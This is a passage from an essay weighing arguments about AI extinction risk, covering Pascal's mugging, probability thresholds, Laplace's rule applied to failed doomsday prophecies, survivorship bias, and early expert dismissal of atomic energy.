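We can test whether an argument depends on enormous numbers of future people by counting only the eight billion or so alive today. A 1% chance that they all die amounts to 80 million expected deaths, and a one-in-a-million chance amounts to 8,000. At the one in 10 quadrillion that Pascal gave the mugger, the figure is less than a millionth of one death, so the risk could matter only if we also counted enormous numbers of future people. Advocates who believe in a 1% risk therefore don't need to count future people to show that the danger matters.

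Most advocates believe the risk is higher than the tiny probabilities in Pascal's mugging. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* reports that people who work in AI safety, when asked how likely humanity was to go extinct in the next decade, gave answers such as 10%, 20% and 50%, and sometimes 99%. None of them said the chance was one in a sextillion but the future was large enough to make up for it. The paper's own guess is about 1%, roughly the chance that a person has red hair.

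These answers are good evidence of what advocates believe, and Cegłowski's charge was about advocates' reasoning. They are a poor guide to how likely extinction is, because people who think the danger is high are more likely to take jobs in AI safety and because forecasters disagree widely.

### Risks of one in a million

In *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* (2023), Gregory Lewis disagrees with skeptics who would dismiss even a probability of one in 1,000 as too small to bother with. He thinks one in ten billion might reasonably remind people of the mugger, but one in a million should not, because people routinely guard against risks of that size.

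People take precautions against very unlikely disasters without being considered victims of Pascal's mugging. For example, a jet engine fails about once in 400,000 flight hours, and Lewis estimates that engine failure causes a fatal crash on at most one flight in a million. Airliners can still fly on their remaining engine, and pilots practise for engine failure in simulators and plan for it before every take-off. Astronomers look for asteroids that could devastate the planet, although the chance of such a collision is between one in a million and one in ten million per century.

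The comparison with flying is weaker than it looks. If one flight in a million crashed, there would be about ten crashes in ten million flights, so the airline industry as a whole would be almost certain to have a crash. It also has records that show how well its precautions work. Asteroid defence is more like AI safety, because the disaster may never happen and humanity could not learn from a failed first attempt, but even there, astronomers can estimate the risk from past impacts.

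Lewis accepts that people may spend too much on precautions of this kind. If they do, it is because the costs exceed the benefits, and a critic has to compare the two to show this. The same applies to AI. Other things being equal, a risk of one in 1,000 gives people a hundred times less reason to act than a risk of 10%, and the money may be better spent elsewhere. But the risk is still far too large to dismiss without making the comparison.

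### Bostrom's astronomical stakes

Cegłowski's charge does fit some of what advocates have written. Bostrom, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), supposes that a billion people could live on Earth at any one time for another billion years. That leaves room for at least 10¹⁶ more lives of normal length. Reducing the risk of losing them by one millionth of one percentage point would be worth a hundred million lives in expectation:

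10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸

If future minds run on computers across the reachable universe, Bostrom's estimate rises to 10⁵² lives. He supposes that this figure has only a 1% chance of being correct, and still concludes that cutting the risk by "one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point" would do as much good as saving a billion lives a hundred billion times over. (That would be 10²⁰ lives. His figures actually multiply to 10³⁰, but the argument doesn't need the extra ten zeros.)

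A reduction that small is 10⁻²⁰, ten thousand times smaller than the probability Pascal gave the mugger in Bostrom's version of the mugging, published four years earlier.

The same article reports that people who have studied the question typically estimate a 10–20% total risk of existential catastrophe (extinction or the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects) this century, from all causes. So Bostrom did not think the danger was remote. But he also writes that perhaps the strongest reason for treating it as significant is the size of what is at stake. On his figures, that reason would still hold if the 10–20% estimate were too high by many orders of magnitude. Skeptics are right to be suspicious of an argument that depends so little on the probability.

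Balfour turns this kind of reasoning into a new mugging in *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, where a stranger in a pub suggests that a descendant of Pascal should buy him a pint. The mugging relies on plausible facts about the long-term future and on the minute chance that an everyday action will affect it, so it needs no magic. If 10¹⁶ lives are at stake, a one-in-a-quadrillion chance that the pint saves humanity is worth ten lives.

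The main problem with probabilities this small is that nobody can tell whether they favour an action or count against it. Buying the pint might doom humanity instead. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* gives the example of an action that makes a stranger late home from work. The delay changes when he and his wife conceive a child, who becomes the wisest person in history. People can invent endless stories like this, but they have no way to judge whether one is more likely than its opposite.

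The essay also mentions the optimizer's curse. Someone who compares many options and picks the one that looks best will tend to pick one they have overestimated, and rougher estimates are likely to make the error larger. Both problems are good reasons to ignore a supposed benefit with a probability of 10⁻²⁰. They matter less for a 1% risk with identifiable causes, though someone choosing between charities should still expect the most speculative one to do less good than estimated.

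A commenter on the essay thought it had misunderstood the critics, because people who mention Pascal are usually objecting to the claim that AI risk matters astronomically more than everything else. The tiny probability in that claim is the chance that a vast future will ever exist, and a high risk of extinction makes it even smaller. For example, if humanity faced a 10% risk of extinction every century, it could expect to last about ten centuries, while Bostrom's billion years is ten million centuries. Anyone who combines his figures with a high present risk must therefore believe that the risk will later fall almost to zero and stay there. This is a strong objection to letting AI risk override every other cause, but it does not affect the 80 million expected deaths among people alive today.

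### Defending a very low probability

Some critics avoid the circularity by arguing directly that the probability is tiny. From the New World's *On the Reasonableness of Low Probabilities in Scaled Systems* objects to the common assumption that any catastrophe people can describe has at least a 1% chance of happening. Twenty fair coins all land heads less than once in a million attempts, and forty less than once in a trillion. The essay argues that large, complex systems often behave similarly, with probabilities close to 0 or 1 outside a narrow range of conditions. It adds that every past scientific and industrial revolution slowed down long before producing anything like superintelligence.

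The essay is right that extremely low probabilities can be reasonable, but the coin calculation assumes that the coins are fair and independent. If there is one chance in 1,000 that somebody has swapped them for two-headed coins, the chance of forty heads is at least one in 1,000. Bostrom makes the same point about scientific estimates of risk: when an analysis gives a minute probability, most of the remaining danger may lie in the possibility that the analysis is wrong. Suppose an analysis puts the risk of AI extinction at one in a trillion, but has a 1% chance of containing a serious mistake, in which case the real risk is 1%. The overall risk is then about one in 10,000:

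0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

From the New World answers that a well-supported pattern should stand until somebody finds contrary evidence or a definite flaw in the method. That is reasonable when there is a lot of data, as there is for coins, but there have been too few industrial revolutions to justify odds of a trillion to one against the next one being different. Even if the probability of an AI catastrophe must be near 0 or near 1, someone still has to work out which.

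### The chance of making a difference

Suppose a town has a 30% chance of flooding this winter, and a stranger offers to hold back the river with a spell for £10. The flood is a serious danger, but the £10 would be wasted. The person paying should care about the chance that their payment prevents the flood. Similarly, defenders of AI safety work who answer the mugging charge by saying that doom is likely still need to show that the work has more than a tiny chance of preventing it.

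In an interview titled *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, Kosonen calls this the No Difference Argument. She thinks it is the strongest of the three arguments she considers for ignoring existential risk because of small probabilities.

People who work on AI safety full time may have a small, but not absurdly small, chance of affecting the outcome. Suppose there is a 10% chance that somebody builds superintelligence this century, and that a team of five researchers can raise the chance of making it safe by 0.3 percentage points over their careers. The chance that superintelligence is built and is safe because of the team's work is then 0.03%. Each member's share is 0.006%, or about one in 17,000.

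Donors usually have a much smaller chance of preventing extinction. A summary of Kosonen's paper on the subject gives a deliberately cautious estimate for $1 billion of spending on AI safety. It assumes that the risk of extinction from AI over the next hundred years is 0.1% and that the money removes a hundredth of that risk, a reduction of one in 100,000. If the effect is proportional to the money, a donor who gives $10,000 has a one in ten billion chance of preventing extinction, while a government that spends $10 billion has a one in 10,000 chance.

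Counting only the eight billion people alive now, the donor saves 0.8 lives in expectation and the government saves 800,000. Both pay $12,500 per expected life, so someone who maximises expected value should rate the two equally. But the donor's chance of one in ten billion is in the range where Lewis thinks worries about Pascal's mugging are reasonable, and the government's chance of one in 10,000 is outside it.

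The donor may also have better options. Kosonen assumes that the same $10,000 would save about 2.5 lives if it went to the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bed nets. On these cautious figures, AI safety does better only if future people count as well. Even then, Kosonen calculates that humanity would need to survive for just 265 years for AI safety to come out ahead. If the risk from AI were 1% instead of 0.1%, and the money still removed a hundredth of it, the donation would save eight present lives in expectation, which is more than the bed nets would save.

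All of this assumes that the money reduces the risk. Research meant to make AI safer might also help companies build powerful systems sooner. A donor who can't tell whether a grant raises or lowers the risk has much the same problem as someone who accepts Pascal's wager but may be praying to the wrong god.

Kosonen replies that the No Difference Argument would stop people from cooperating to prevent disasters. She imagines an asteroid heading for Earth and many defence systems, each with a tiny chance of hitting it. Suppose there are 100,000 systems, each with a one-in-20,000 chance. If every operator decides that this chance is too small to bother with, the asteroid hits. If they all fire, the chance that at least one succeeds is more than 99%. Kosonen concludes that people should consider what they can achieve together, and that together they have a reasonable chance of reducing existential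 risk.

A commenter on the summary questioned why an individual should care about this collective probability, since people can choose only their own actions and each operator's decision to fire still makes almost no difference. Kosonen discusses some answers, including rule utilitarianism, the view that people should follow the rules that would have the best results if everyone followed them. The disagreement is serious for a donor with $10,000, but much less so for a government, which can order all 100,000 systems to fire.

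### Ignoring probabilities below a threshold

The simplest way to avoid paying the mugger is to treat very small probabilities as zero. In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, the philosopher Bradley Monton recommends doing this however much is at stake, because people who always maximise expected value can needlessly end up poor and close to death.

Kosonen lists several proposed thresholds below which probabilities can be ignored. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon chose one in 10,000, the chance that a 56-year-old man would die on a given day, which he thought reasonable people ignored. The mathematician Condorcet used similar reasoning to arrive at one in 144,768. Monton prefers one in two quadrillion but thinks people can reasonably choose different thresholds. The table applies these thresholds to the probabilities discussed above.

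| Probability | Buffon (1 in 10,000) | Condorcet (1 in 144,768) | Monton (1 in 2 quadrillion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI risk of 10% | counts | counts | counts |
| AI risk of 1% | counts | counts | counts |
| AI risk of one in a million | ignored | ignored | counts |
| $10,000 donor's chance of preventing extinction (1 in 10 billion) | ignored | ignored | counts |
| Mugger keeps his promise (1 in 10 quadrillion) | ignored | ignored | ignored |
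| Bostrom's smallest reduction in risk (10⁻²⁰) | ignored | ignored | ignored |

None of these thresholds excludes an AI risk of 1%. To dismiss the risk this way, a skeptic has to adopt a threshold like Buffon's and also argue that the probability is below one in 10,000, which requires evidence about AI.

Yudkowsky himself follows a rule close to Buffon's. He writes in *Being Half-Rational About Pascal's Wager is Even Worse* that anyone who plans their life around a one-in-10,000 chance of a huge payoff is almost certain to fail, unless they have underestimated the chance. So one of the best-known advocates of AI risk rejects the reasoning that Cegłowski considers the hallmark of AI risk arguments. Applied strictly, his rule would also mean that the researcher with one chance in 17,000 should find another job, unless the rule applies to the whole field's chance of success.

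The result of applying a probability threshold depends, awkwardly, on how people divide up the possibilities. Kosonen points out that the chance of an existential catastrophe may be tiny between one and two o'clock on a particular afternoon in 2055, and also tiny in the next hour. A 10% risk spread evenly over a century comes to about one in nine million per hour. Someone who applied Buffon's threshold to each hour separately would ignore the entire 10% risk.

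Lewis estimates that crossing a road in Britain without looking carries a risk of injury of about eight in a million. That is below Buffon's threshold, so a pedestrian who follows Buffon would never need to look. But crossing this way once a day for 80 years would bring the risk to about 20%. Lewis suggests that a risk deserves attention if it exceeds one in a million on at least one reasonable way of dividing it up. That standard gives pedestrians a reason to look, but it also makes AI risk harder to dismiss.

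*Deontological decision theory* (Barrington, 2022) also points out that a person who ignores everything below a probability threshold doesn't care whether an ignored risk becomes a thousand times smaller, or whether the outcome would be one death or a million. Kosonen adds that such a person would see no advantage in a free lottery ticket. She also considers a more careful method that ignores only the very best and very worst outcomes when they are improbable enough. It handles the lottery ticket correctly, but people who follow it can end up paying for something they could have kept for free. It probably wouldn't exclude extinction, because even worse futures, such as ones full of suffering, have a reasonable chance of happening.

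*A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (2021), by Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas, shows that every theory of how to value uncertain prospects has some unpleasant consequence. Suppose someone is certain to have one good year of life. They can swap it for a 99% chance of a thousand good years, then swap that for a slightly smaller chance of a million, and so on. Each trade multiplies the probability by 0.99 and the prize by a thousand, so each looks worth taking. After about 3,700 trades, the chance of winning anything is the same as the chance Pascal gave the mugger. Someone who is happy with that final gamble is reckless. Someone who refuses one of the trades gives up an enormous gain to avoid a slight increase in risk. Someone who likes every trade but prefers the original year to the final gamble has inconsistent preferences.

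Philosophers still disagree about which of these consequences to accept. Kokotajlo (2018) surveys the options and thinks it naive to say that preventing extinction should come first even if the chance of success is one in a quadrillion. He thinks it equally naive to call people who work on the long-term future victims of Pascal's mugging, because it is hard to find a rule that dismisses their projects but not seat belts, voting or safer nuclear reactors.

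## Failed doomsday prophecies: what a record of false alarms shows

A skeptic who thinks the chance of AI extinction is tiny needs evidence for that, and many point to history. People have been predicting the end of the world for about two thousand years, and none of these predictions has come true. This argument applies the outside view again, this time to the prediction instead of the people making it. Forecasters call a set of similar past cases a reference class, and the share of them that came true the base rate. The base rate for predictions of the end of the world is zero so far.

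### Five predictions that failed

William Miller, an American Baptist preacher, calculated from the Bible that Christ would return by 21 March 1844. When nothing happened, his followers moved the date to April and then to 22 October. Historians call the October failure the Great Disappointment.

In 1954 Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago, said aliens had warned her that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December, and that flying saucers would rescue her followers first. Neither the saucers nor the flood arrived. Three psychologists had joined the group posing as believers, and their book *When Prophecy Fails* (1956) reported that the disappointed followers became more convinced and began looking for recruits. The book helped launch the theory of cognitive dissonance and encouraged people to expect failed prophets to become more committed to their beliefs.

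That account may be badly wrong. Thomas Kelly, an independent scholar (not the philosopher of the same name), studied the newly unsealed papers of one of the psychologists. In *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”* (2025), he found that the group had been recruiting for months before the flood date, and that afterwards Martin recanted and the group broke up. Henry Riecken, one of the psychologists, had posed as a spiritual authority. When the saucers failed to come, he told a leading member that he was losing his faith, then came back into the house and announced that his doubts had gone. Martin brightened and wrote the message explaining why the flood had not come. Not everyone thinks Kelly's arguments overturn the study, according to a report in The Debrief quoted in *Did Leon Festinger commit some sort of research fraud?* (SocraticGadfly, 2025). But several later studies of other groups also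 found that failed prophecies made believers less enthusiastic.

The biologist Paul Ehrlich, who died in March 2026, is probably the skeptics' favourite example. The Washington Examiner's *Paul Ehrlich 1932-2026* (2026) quotes his forecast that "sometime between 1970 and 1985, the world will undergo vast famines", in which hundreds of millions of people would starve. He made the idea famous in *The Population Bomb* (1968). The world's population has since grown from about 3.5 billion to about 8.1 billion, while rates of undernourishment and death from famine have fallen. Particle.news' *Paul R. Ehrlich Dies at 93, Leaving a Polarizing Population Legacy* (2026) lists better crops, more trade and faster relief as the usual explanations.

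The year 2000 bug arose because many computer programs stored years as two digits and so could not tell 2000 from 1900. People feared that planes would crash at midnight on 1 January 2000, banks and power grids would fail, and society might stop functioning, but very little went wrong.

In 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky guessed that advanced nanotechnology, which would build things atom by atom, would arrive by 2010, and he expected it to destroy humanity by default. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* counts this failed forecast against relying on his judgement about AI. He has since disowned his writing from that period, but this is still the most relevant of the five failures for anyone who believes in AI doom because they trust him, since he was making the same kind of prediction then.

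### From Ehrlich to Yudkowsky

In 2023, days after Yudkowsky wrote in Time that superhuman AI would most likely kill everyone, the website Pessimists Archive published an article comparing him to Ehrlich. The article, republished by Human Progress (2023), opens with a line that sounds like Yudkowsky but that Ehrlich said more than fifty years earlier: "Sometime in the next 15 years, the end will come." It calls both men fearmongers who are too invested in their positions to question them. False alarms can also do great harm. The article blames fears of overpopulation for forced sterilisation in India and the one-child policy in China.

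Human Progress ends by asking for the latest date at which, if doom has not arrived, Yudkowsky will admit that he was wrong. That is a fair question for anyone who predicts disaster, but his main claim is about what will happen if somebody builds superhuman AI. A year in which nobody builds it does not test that claim, just as a year without nuclear war does not test a theory about what nuclear war would do to the climate. Ehrlich gave dates, which have passed, whereas Yudkowsky came closest to giving one when he remarked that children conceived in 2022 had "a fair chance" of living to see kindergarten. Those children will reach kindergarten age in about 2027 or 2028, and their survival would not contradict him. By not committing to a date, he avoids being proved wrong but also gives up the chance to build a record that would earn people's trust.

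Ben Landau-Taylor makes the comparison more carefully in *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (Palladium, April 2026). In the pattern he describes, intellectuals identify something that would destroy civilisation if taken to an extreme, and their reasoning is usually sound. Some of them then vividly describe it happening within a decade or two, on much weaker grounds. Activists and journalists drop the caveats. After twenty or thirty years the public loses interest, usually without anyone having refuted the original argument. Landau-Taylor thinks the AI doom argument is following this pattern and that its proponents have leapt from "possible in principle" to "happening soon".

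In *The Doom Franchise* (2026), the computer scientist Ben Recht, who teaches a seminar on forecasting, calls the believers in AI doom around San Francisco a "millenarian death cult". He thinks the only new thing about them is their use of computers. He compares their charts with *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 book that used a computer simulation to predict environmental collapse, and warns that exponential curves soon produce alarming numbers.

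*In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (DeGeurin, 2026) describes a calculation about overpopulation. Three researchers found that if past trends continued, the number of people on Earth would become infinite on about that date, which passed a few weeks ago. Lists of failed doomsdays include their calculation, but since no population can be infinite, it really showed that the trend had to break, and it did.

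Landau-Taylor and Recht both complain that forecasters have too little evidence for their curves. That may well be true of AI forecasts, but showing it requires examining the forecasts. Landau-Taylor accepts this and says people should judge each predicted apocalypse on its technical merits.

### What 200 failures are worth

Someone who wants a number from the record can use a rule that the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised for estimating the chance of an event from its history. If something has happened s times in n trials, the rule puts the chance that it happens next time at:

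(s + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

Laplace assumed that before the first trial, every success rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Each failure makes the high rates less credible. His formula averages all the rates, weighting each by how credible it still is. After n failures and no successes, the average is 1/(n + 2).

Lists of dated predictions of the end of the world run to roughly 200 entries. After 200 failures, Laplace's rule puts the chance that the next prediction is correct at 1/202, or about 0.5%, which is low but well above zero. A skeptic would need almost a million failed prophecies to get that chance down to one in a million.

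After 200 failed prophecies, Laplace's rule gives the next one about a 0.5% chance of coming true. Few people would put it that high, and they are right not to, because the rule starts by giving the first prophecy a 50% chance, which is far too high. Suppose a skeptic starts at one in a million instead, and gives that figure the weight of one success in a million earlier trials. Another 200 failures lower the estimate only to one in 1,000,200, so the skeptic's confidence comes from what they already believed about how the world works. That is good enough for religious prophecies, since the skeptic had no reason to expect the Last Judgment on any particular date, but for AI the starting figure is itself in dispute.

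The entries are not independent either. The radio preacher Harold Camping predicted six of the dates, between 1994 and 2011, and Herbert Armstrong, founder of the Worldwide Church of God, predicted four. If the 200 dates came from only 100 separate lines of reasoning, the estimate would double to about 1%.

### Which predictions belong in the record

All of this assumes that a warning about AI belongs in the same class as Miller's and Martin's prophecies. It could also be grouped with other fears about technology, warnings from scientists, or all warnings of mass death. Statisticians call the difficulty of choosing a class the reference class problem, and it has no general solution because any case belongs to many classes.

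People have predicted few technological apocalypses. The Victorians feared that rail travel would drive passengers mad, not that it would end the world, though skeptics often cite trains and electricity as earlier cases of the same fear. Landau-Taylor finds no popular fear of a technological apocalypse before the First World War and counts roughly eight since then: ever more destructive warfare, nuclear explosions, worldwide fallout, nuclear winter, overpopulation, exhausted resources, pollution and global warming. If all eight count as failures, Laplace's rule of succession gives a 1/10 chance that the next such prediction comes true. But four of them are unresolved, since nobody has fought a large nuclear war and the planet is still warming. Excluding those four raises the estimate to 1/6.

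The philosopher Neil Levy proposes separating doomsday predictions by who believes them. In *Dreaming of the End of the World*, he accepts that people enjoy stories about the apocalypse and should therefore be a little suspicious of them. In a 2012 poll, one person in seven said the end of the world was near, but hardly anybody behaved as if they believed it. Experts differ from the public when they collect evidence carefully and act on their conclusions. Few experts found Ehrlich convincing. Almost no experts in the 1970s predicted an ice age, though people now say they did, and most papers on the subject at the time predicted warming. Without those two famous failures, the record of expert warnings looks much better. Levy thinks it is too early to say whether the experts who fear AI are responding to good evidence.

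Widening the class to all warnings of mass death brings in some that came true. In 1932 the British politicians Stanley Baldwin and Clement Attlee told Parliament that aerial bombing would wipe out civilisation in the next war. Civilisation survived, so their speeches were false alarms as predictions of its end. But they count as successes in the wider class, because the war killed about 7% of Europe's people and bombers destroyed whole cities.

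The table applies Laplace's rule to each class. Nobody has made a proper count for the last two rows, so their figures are invented to illustrate the rule.

| Reference class | Came true | Failed | Chance that the next one comes true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dated predictions of the end of the world | 0 | 200 | 0.5% |
| Popular technological apocalypses since 1918 | 0 | 8 | 10% |
| The same, leaving out nuclear war and warming | 0 | 4 | 17% |
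| Warnings of mass death from any source (invented) | 10 | 190 | 5% |
| Warnings of serious harm that most experts accepted (invented) | 3 | 7 | 33% |

Proponents should not rely heavily on the 10% and 17% figures, which are high mainly because the classes are small. With few cases, Laplace's rule stays closer to its starting point of 50%. The last two rows also estimate the chance of terrible harm, which is much more common than extinction. Skeptics can reach 0.5% only by treating a warning from computer scientists as the same kind of thing as a message from a flying saucer. If they could show that, the other 199 cases would add little to their argument.

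The record of false alarms does give people a good reason to ignore a prophecy they know nothing else about. Landau-Taylor says that demand for apocalypses far exceeds supply. If so, stories of doom will become popular whether or not they are true, and their popularity is not evidence for or against them.

### Nobody records a correct prophecy of extinction

A list of past doomsday prophecies can't include a correct prediction of human extinction, because nobody would be alive to add it. Anyone who reads such a list will therefore find that humanity survived every entry, whether they live in a safe world or have been lucky.

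Survivorship bias affects this record only for predictions that would have left no witnesses if they had come true. Billions of people would have survived Ehrlich's famines or the year 2000 bug, so the failure of those warnings is ordinary evidence. The same is true of some religious prophecies. Camping expected God to take about 3% of humanity to heaven on 21 May 2011, five months before the end of the world, so the other 97% could presumably have confirmed the first part of his prediction.

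People disagree about what a record of false alarms shows about the risk of true extinction. In *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom argue that people who study past catastrophes will underestimate the risk of catastrophes that would have left no one to study them. Taken to its limit, this argument implies that our survival is no evidence about how likely extinction is, because survivors could not have observed anything else.

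A thought experiment from the philosopher John Leslie supports the opposite view. A prisoner faces a firing squad of fifty marksmen, and all of them miss. He has every reason to suspect that they missed on purpose, even though he would not be there to wonder about it if they had hit him. Similarly, suppose that humanity has survived 200 threats. If each had a 1% chance of killing everyone, the chance of surviving them all was only about 13%. If each had a one-in-10,000 chance, it was 98%. On Leslie's view, survival therefore favours the safer hypothesis by about seven to one, while on the other view it favours neither.

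Leslie's reasoning seems the better of the two here, because humanity existed before the threats it survived, just as the prisoner existed before the shooting started. But his reasoning shows only that past threats were probably mild.

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall use survival in this way in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (2019). Our species has existed for at least 200,000 years. If natural causes had a constant probability p of wiping it out each year, its chance of lasting this long would be:

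(1 − p)^200,000

If the annual risk of extinction were one in 87,000, or about 0.1% per century, humanity would have had a 10% chance of surviving 200,000 years, so the true risk is probably lower. At one in 14,000, the chance would be less than one in a million, so a risk that high is extremely unlikely. The three researchers think survivor selection is unlikely to distort the result much. Anyone looking back must belong to a species that has survived so far, but that species need not have survived for 200,000 years.

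The bound covers asteroids, volcanoes and other dangers that were present all along, including undiscovered ones. As the researchers point out, it does not cover dangers that our ancestors never faced. ChatGPT appeared four years ago, and the same calculation over four years would rule out only annual risks above about 44%, and only for systems like the ones people had during those years.

Other planets might supply a longer record. *Why I am not too worried about AIpocalypse* argues that if civilisations regularly built AI that destroyed them and then spread through space, we should see the effects, but we see none among more than a trillion nearby stars. However, there may be no other civilisations nearby, and we could not detect from here an AI that killed its makers but did not spread. Survivor selection also applies, because if such an AI had reached Earth, we would not be here to observe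 it.

### Disasters that people prevented

The year 2000 bug is hard to count as a false alarm because the fault was real. A programmer could set a test computer's clock forward and watch the software fail. Programmers spent more than a decade finding and repairing such errors, and governments spent billions. The United States and Russia worked together to keep a glitch in their early-warning systems from starting a nuclear war. Some skeptics say that countries that did much less also had little trouble. If so, part of the money was wasted, but the repairs may still have prevented some failures.

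The warning that unrepaired programs would fail was true, although the prediction that civilisation would break down was false. Anyone compiling a record of false alarms has to choose which of these claims to count.

How prevented disasters are counted can change the estimate a great deal. If ten warnings all passed without disaster, but three did so only because people acted in time, Laplace's rule gives a 1/12 chance, or about 8%, that the next warning ends in disaster. That estimate assumes people respond as they usually do. Estimating the chance if nobody responds requires counting the three prevented disasters as disasters, which gives 4/12, or about 33%. Skeptics who use the record to argue that precautions are unnecessary will usually quote the 8% figure, but their argument requires the 33% one.

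A failed prophet can also always use prevention as an excuse by saying that the warning worked. Proponents need separate evidence that the danger was real, such as the software that failed on the test computer. Ehrlich has a weak claim to this defence, because plant breeders had developed the new wheat before his book appeared, and he had announced that the battle to feed humanity was already over. Pollution is a stronger case. Landau-Taylor includes it among the apocalypses that never came, but he also describes how wealthy countries required factories to filter and treat their waste, and how safer substitutes replaced the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer.

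### Coffee and the chain reaction

Most people who bring up false alarms mention only one. In 2024 Scott Alexander wrote an essay about what he called the "coffeepocalypse", after an online thread argued that AI would be safe because people had once feared coffee and it turned out to be safe. The AI researcher Yann LeCun has also compared fear of AI to fear of coffee, according to the blogger algon33.

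Alexander could not see how anyone found this argument convincing. People have worried about some things that never happened and others that did, so a single example shows only that false alarms exist, which everybody already knew. He compared it to arguing that AI must be a fish because somebody once wrongly denied that halibut are fish.

Alexander then noticed that he had once liked an argument with the same fault. The computer scientist Stuart Russell tells audiences that Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction. Alexander had taken this as a good warning against being too sure that superintelligence is impossible. But one wrongly dismissed danger is no more informative than one false alarm. Many people have correctly called things impossible, such as perpetual motion machines.

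Alexander considers several defences of arguing from examples, but they would help both sides equally. One is that an example can prove that an exception exists. This refutes someone who is absolutely certain, but few people are, and nobody should expect to win the lottery because somebody else did. Another is that an example may remind listeners of many similar cases they already know. This works only if they know whether people more often panic over nothing or ignore a real danger. People panicked over coffee and video games, but Alexander points out that they worried too little and too late about tobacco, leaded petrol and the opioid OxyContin.

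Alexander's last suggestion was that an example might be a small piece of evidence to add to others. Whether it is depends on how the speaker found it. If someone picked a past warning at random and it turned out to be false, listeners should become slightly more doubtful of warnings in general. If the speaker went looking for a false alarm, finding one is almost no evidence, because a determined person always can. The same goes for a proponent who went looking for Rutherford. Alexander ended the essay still unsure what people who use the coffee argument are thinking.

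Even the fear of coffee may not have been a false alarm. Kings feared that coffee houses would breed revolution, and Alexander notes in the essay that they did, in both England and France. algon33 argues that this is typical. Critics said that machines would put textile workers out of work, that books would weaken people's memories and that television would harm reading, and in his view all of that happened. The critics mostly missed the benefits, which he thinks were greater. That is somewhat reassuring about new technology in general, but benefits could not make up for extinction, because nobody would be alive to enjoy them.

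### Living at a special time

The writer Freddie deBoer has a more general reason to distrust predictions that everything is about to change. *The Temporal Copernican Principle* takes its name from the astronomical principle that Earth has no privileged place in the universe. DeBoer supposes that human beings will exist for 300,000 years, of which a 100-year life covers about 0.03% (he wrote 0.33%, misplacing the decimal point). He argues that it would be a remarkable coincidence if the most important period in history fell within that lifetime, and that people naturally tend to think their own time is special. He doesn't rule out that ours is the most important period, but says the claim needs extraordinary evidence.

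Alexander, whom deBoer had named among the offenders, replied in *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism* (2024). He pointed out that humanity probably came closest to destroying itself in 1983, when a Soviet false alarm nearly led to nuclear war. That was within deBoer's lifetime, so either a very unlikely coincidence had already happened or the calculation was wrong.

Alexander thinks the calculation works for events that are equally likely in any year, such as asteroid strikes. Other events depend on how many people are alive. About 7% of all humans who have ever lived are alive now, so there is roughly a 7% chance that the greatest playwright so far is among them. Inventions depend on technological and economic progress, which has been very uneven over time. Measured by proportional growth, roughly 15–20% of all progress has happened since deBoer was born. Alexander therefore gives about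 a 15% chance that the most important advance in history so far falls within deBoer's lifetime. There have been two changes on the scale of the agricultural and industrial revolutions, so he doubles this to get about a 30% chance that deBoer will see another.

These rough numbers concern a technological revolution, not the end of the world. For the end of the world, Alexander tentatively offers 7%. If everyone died tomorrow, 7% of all the people who had ever lived would have been there to see it, so being one of them would not be a freak coincidence. He admits that this isn't the chance that it will happen, which he doesn't know how to calculate.

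How strong the evidence has to be depends on the starting probability. To reach even odds, someone who starts at 0.03% needs evidence that is about 3,000 times as likely if the revolution is coming as if it isn't, while someone who starts at 15% needs evidence that is about six times as likely.

DeBoer's point about psychology still holds after this correction. His later essay *The Rage of the AI Guy* lists believers in an imminent new age, including a Xhosa girl in southern Africa whose people slaughtered their cattle because of her prophecy and then starved. He says such believers always think they are smarter than earlier ones, and so think they are right where the earlier ones were wrong. That is a good reason to distrust the feeling of living at a turning point, but it does not affect an estimate based on economic growth, which does not depend on that feeling.

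Alexander himself puts little weight on his 30%, because direct evidence can quickly overwhelm a prior. For example, only about 0.05% of people are born in Los Angeles, but anyone who can see the Hollywood sign from the maternity ward should disregard that figure. DeBoer also wants direct evidence, and will believe in an AI revolution when somebody can show him changes as visible as those the car brought. Within 25 years of the car becoming a mass product, he writes, Americans only had to walk outside to see what it had changed.

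## Nuclear weapons: a danger that experts once called absurd

DeBoer wants evidence that people can see by walking outside, which would have been a poor standard for the atomic bomb. Most people saw no sign of the bomb until August 1945, when the United States destroyed Hiroshima with one. By then physicists had been arguing for forty years about whether anyone could release the energy inside atoms, and some of the best had called the idea absurd.

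Proponents of the AI extinction argument often use this history as a consistency test. They ask whether a skeptic's reason for dismissing the danger from AI would also have led people to dismiss a danger that proved real, given what they knew at the time. If so, the skeptic has to give up that reason or explain why AI is different. But one failure doesn't make a rule useless, as Scott Alexander pointed out about this example on Astral Codex Ten, so it matters what the experts said about atomic energy and why.

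### Moonshine

On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the world's leading nuclear physicist, spoke to the British Association for the Advancement of Science in Leicester. According to *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), a report in the journal Nature, he warned that hopes of getting power from atoms were "the merest moonshine". *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) quotes a more careful version, which limits the claim to what people could do "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge".

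Rutherford had a good reason for saying this. The year before, two of his colleagues had split lithium nuclei by firing protons at them. Each split released about 17 times the energy of a one-million-volt proton, but only about one proton in a hundred million hit its target. At that voltage, the experimenters put in roughly six million times as much energy as they got out. According to Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011), using this method for power would be about as efficient as running an engine on the antimatter that physicists make at CERN.

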